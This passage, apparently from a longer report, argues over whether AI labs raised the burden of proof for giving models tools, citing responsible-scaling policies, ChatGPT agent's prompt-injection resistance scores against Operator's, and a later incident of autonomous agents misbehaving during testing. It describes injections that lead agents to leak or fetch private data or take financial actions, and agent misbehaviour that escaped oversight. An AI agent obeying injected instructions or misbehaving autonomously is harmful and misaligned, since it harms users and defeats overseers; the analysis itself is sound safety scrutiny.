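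There was also little time to solve the safety issues. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections in May 2025, seven months after introducing computer use. Anthropic's argument did not include a point at which it would withdraw the feature if those issues remained unsolved. Without such a point, the argument supports giving models access while they are weak but provides no reason to remove it once they are strong and customers already depend on it.

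Waiting also carries risk. If companies had kept tools away from every model until 2026, they might have first encountered prompt injection in agents capable of hacking real companies. OpenAI's two years of tests did not solve the problem, but they produced filters, confirmation steps and some idea of how often each safeguard fails.

### Did the burden of proof rise with capability?

The WebGPT team advised raising the burden of proof as models became more capable. If companies had followed that advice, a harmless launch with a weak model would not have made the next launch easier to justify, and the precedent reply would be much weaker.

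For some dangers, the safety requirements did rise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, introduced in 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2024 update, which has since been revised, still required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic applied the stricter Level 3 standard to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed it, because it wanted to develop and refine the protections in advance.

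OpenAI took a similar approach to ChatGPT agent. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice create a severe biological threat, but as a precaution it treated the agent as if it could and turned on the corresponding safeguards. It did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

But these rules mostly concerned what a model knew, particularly about biological and chemical weapons. They did not set a standard that a model had to meet before it could use a browser or someone's email. OpenAI published scores for ChatGPT agent's resistance to injection without setting a pass mark. Some of the scores were lower than those of its predecessor, Operator, when that product ran on OpenAI's o3 model:

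| Test of the model without other defenses | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a web page | 89% | 95% |
| Does not leak data already in the conversation | 80% | 78% |
| Does not fetch private data and leak it | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial actions | 98% | 89% |

The new agent had more tools than Operator, and OpenAI acknowledged that a successful injection could therefore do more damage. Under a rising burden of proof, the agent should have had to do better than Operator on every row, but it did so on only one. OpenAI may have compensated with its filters and confirmations, but it did not publish a score for the whole system.

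In the LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent*, a contributor who tracks companies' safety claims pointed out that OpenAI had also written nothing about misalignment in the agent's system card. OpenAI seemed to consider autonomy the capability most relevant to misalignment, but did not appear to measure it. A year later, the Hugging Face incident centered on misbehavior by autonomous agents.

That incident happened during training and testing, where the WebGPT paper had specifically called for the burden of proof to rise. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert. AISI began to require a positive reason for internet access only after the July incidents, more than four years after the WebGPT paper.
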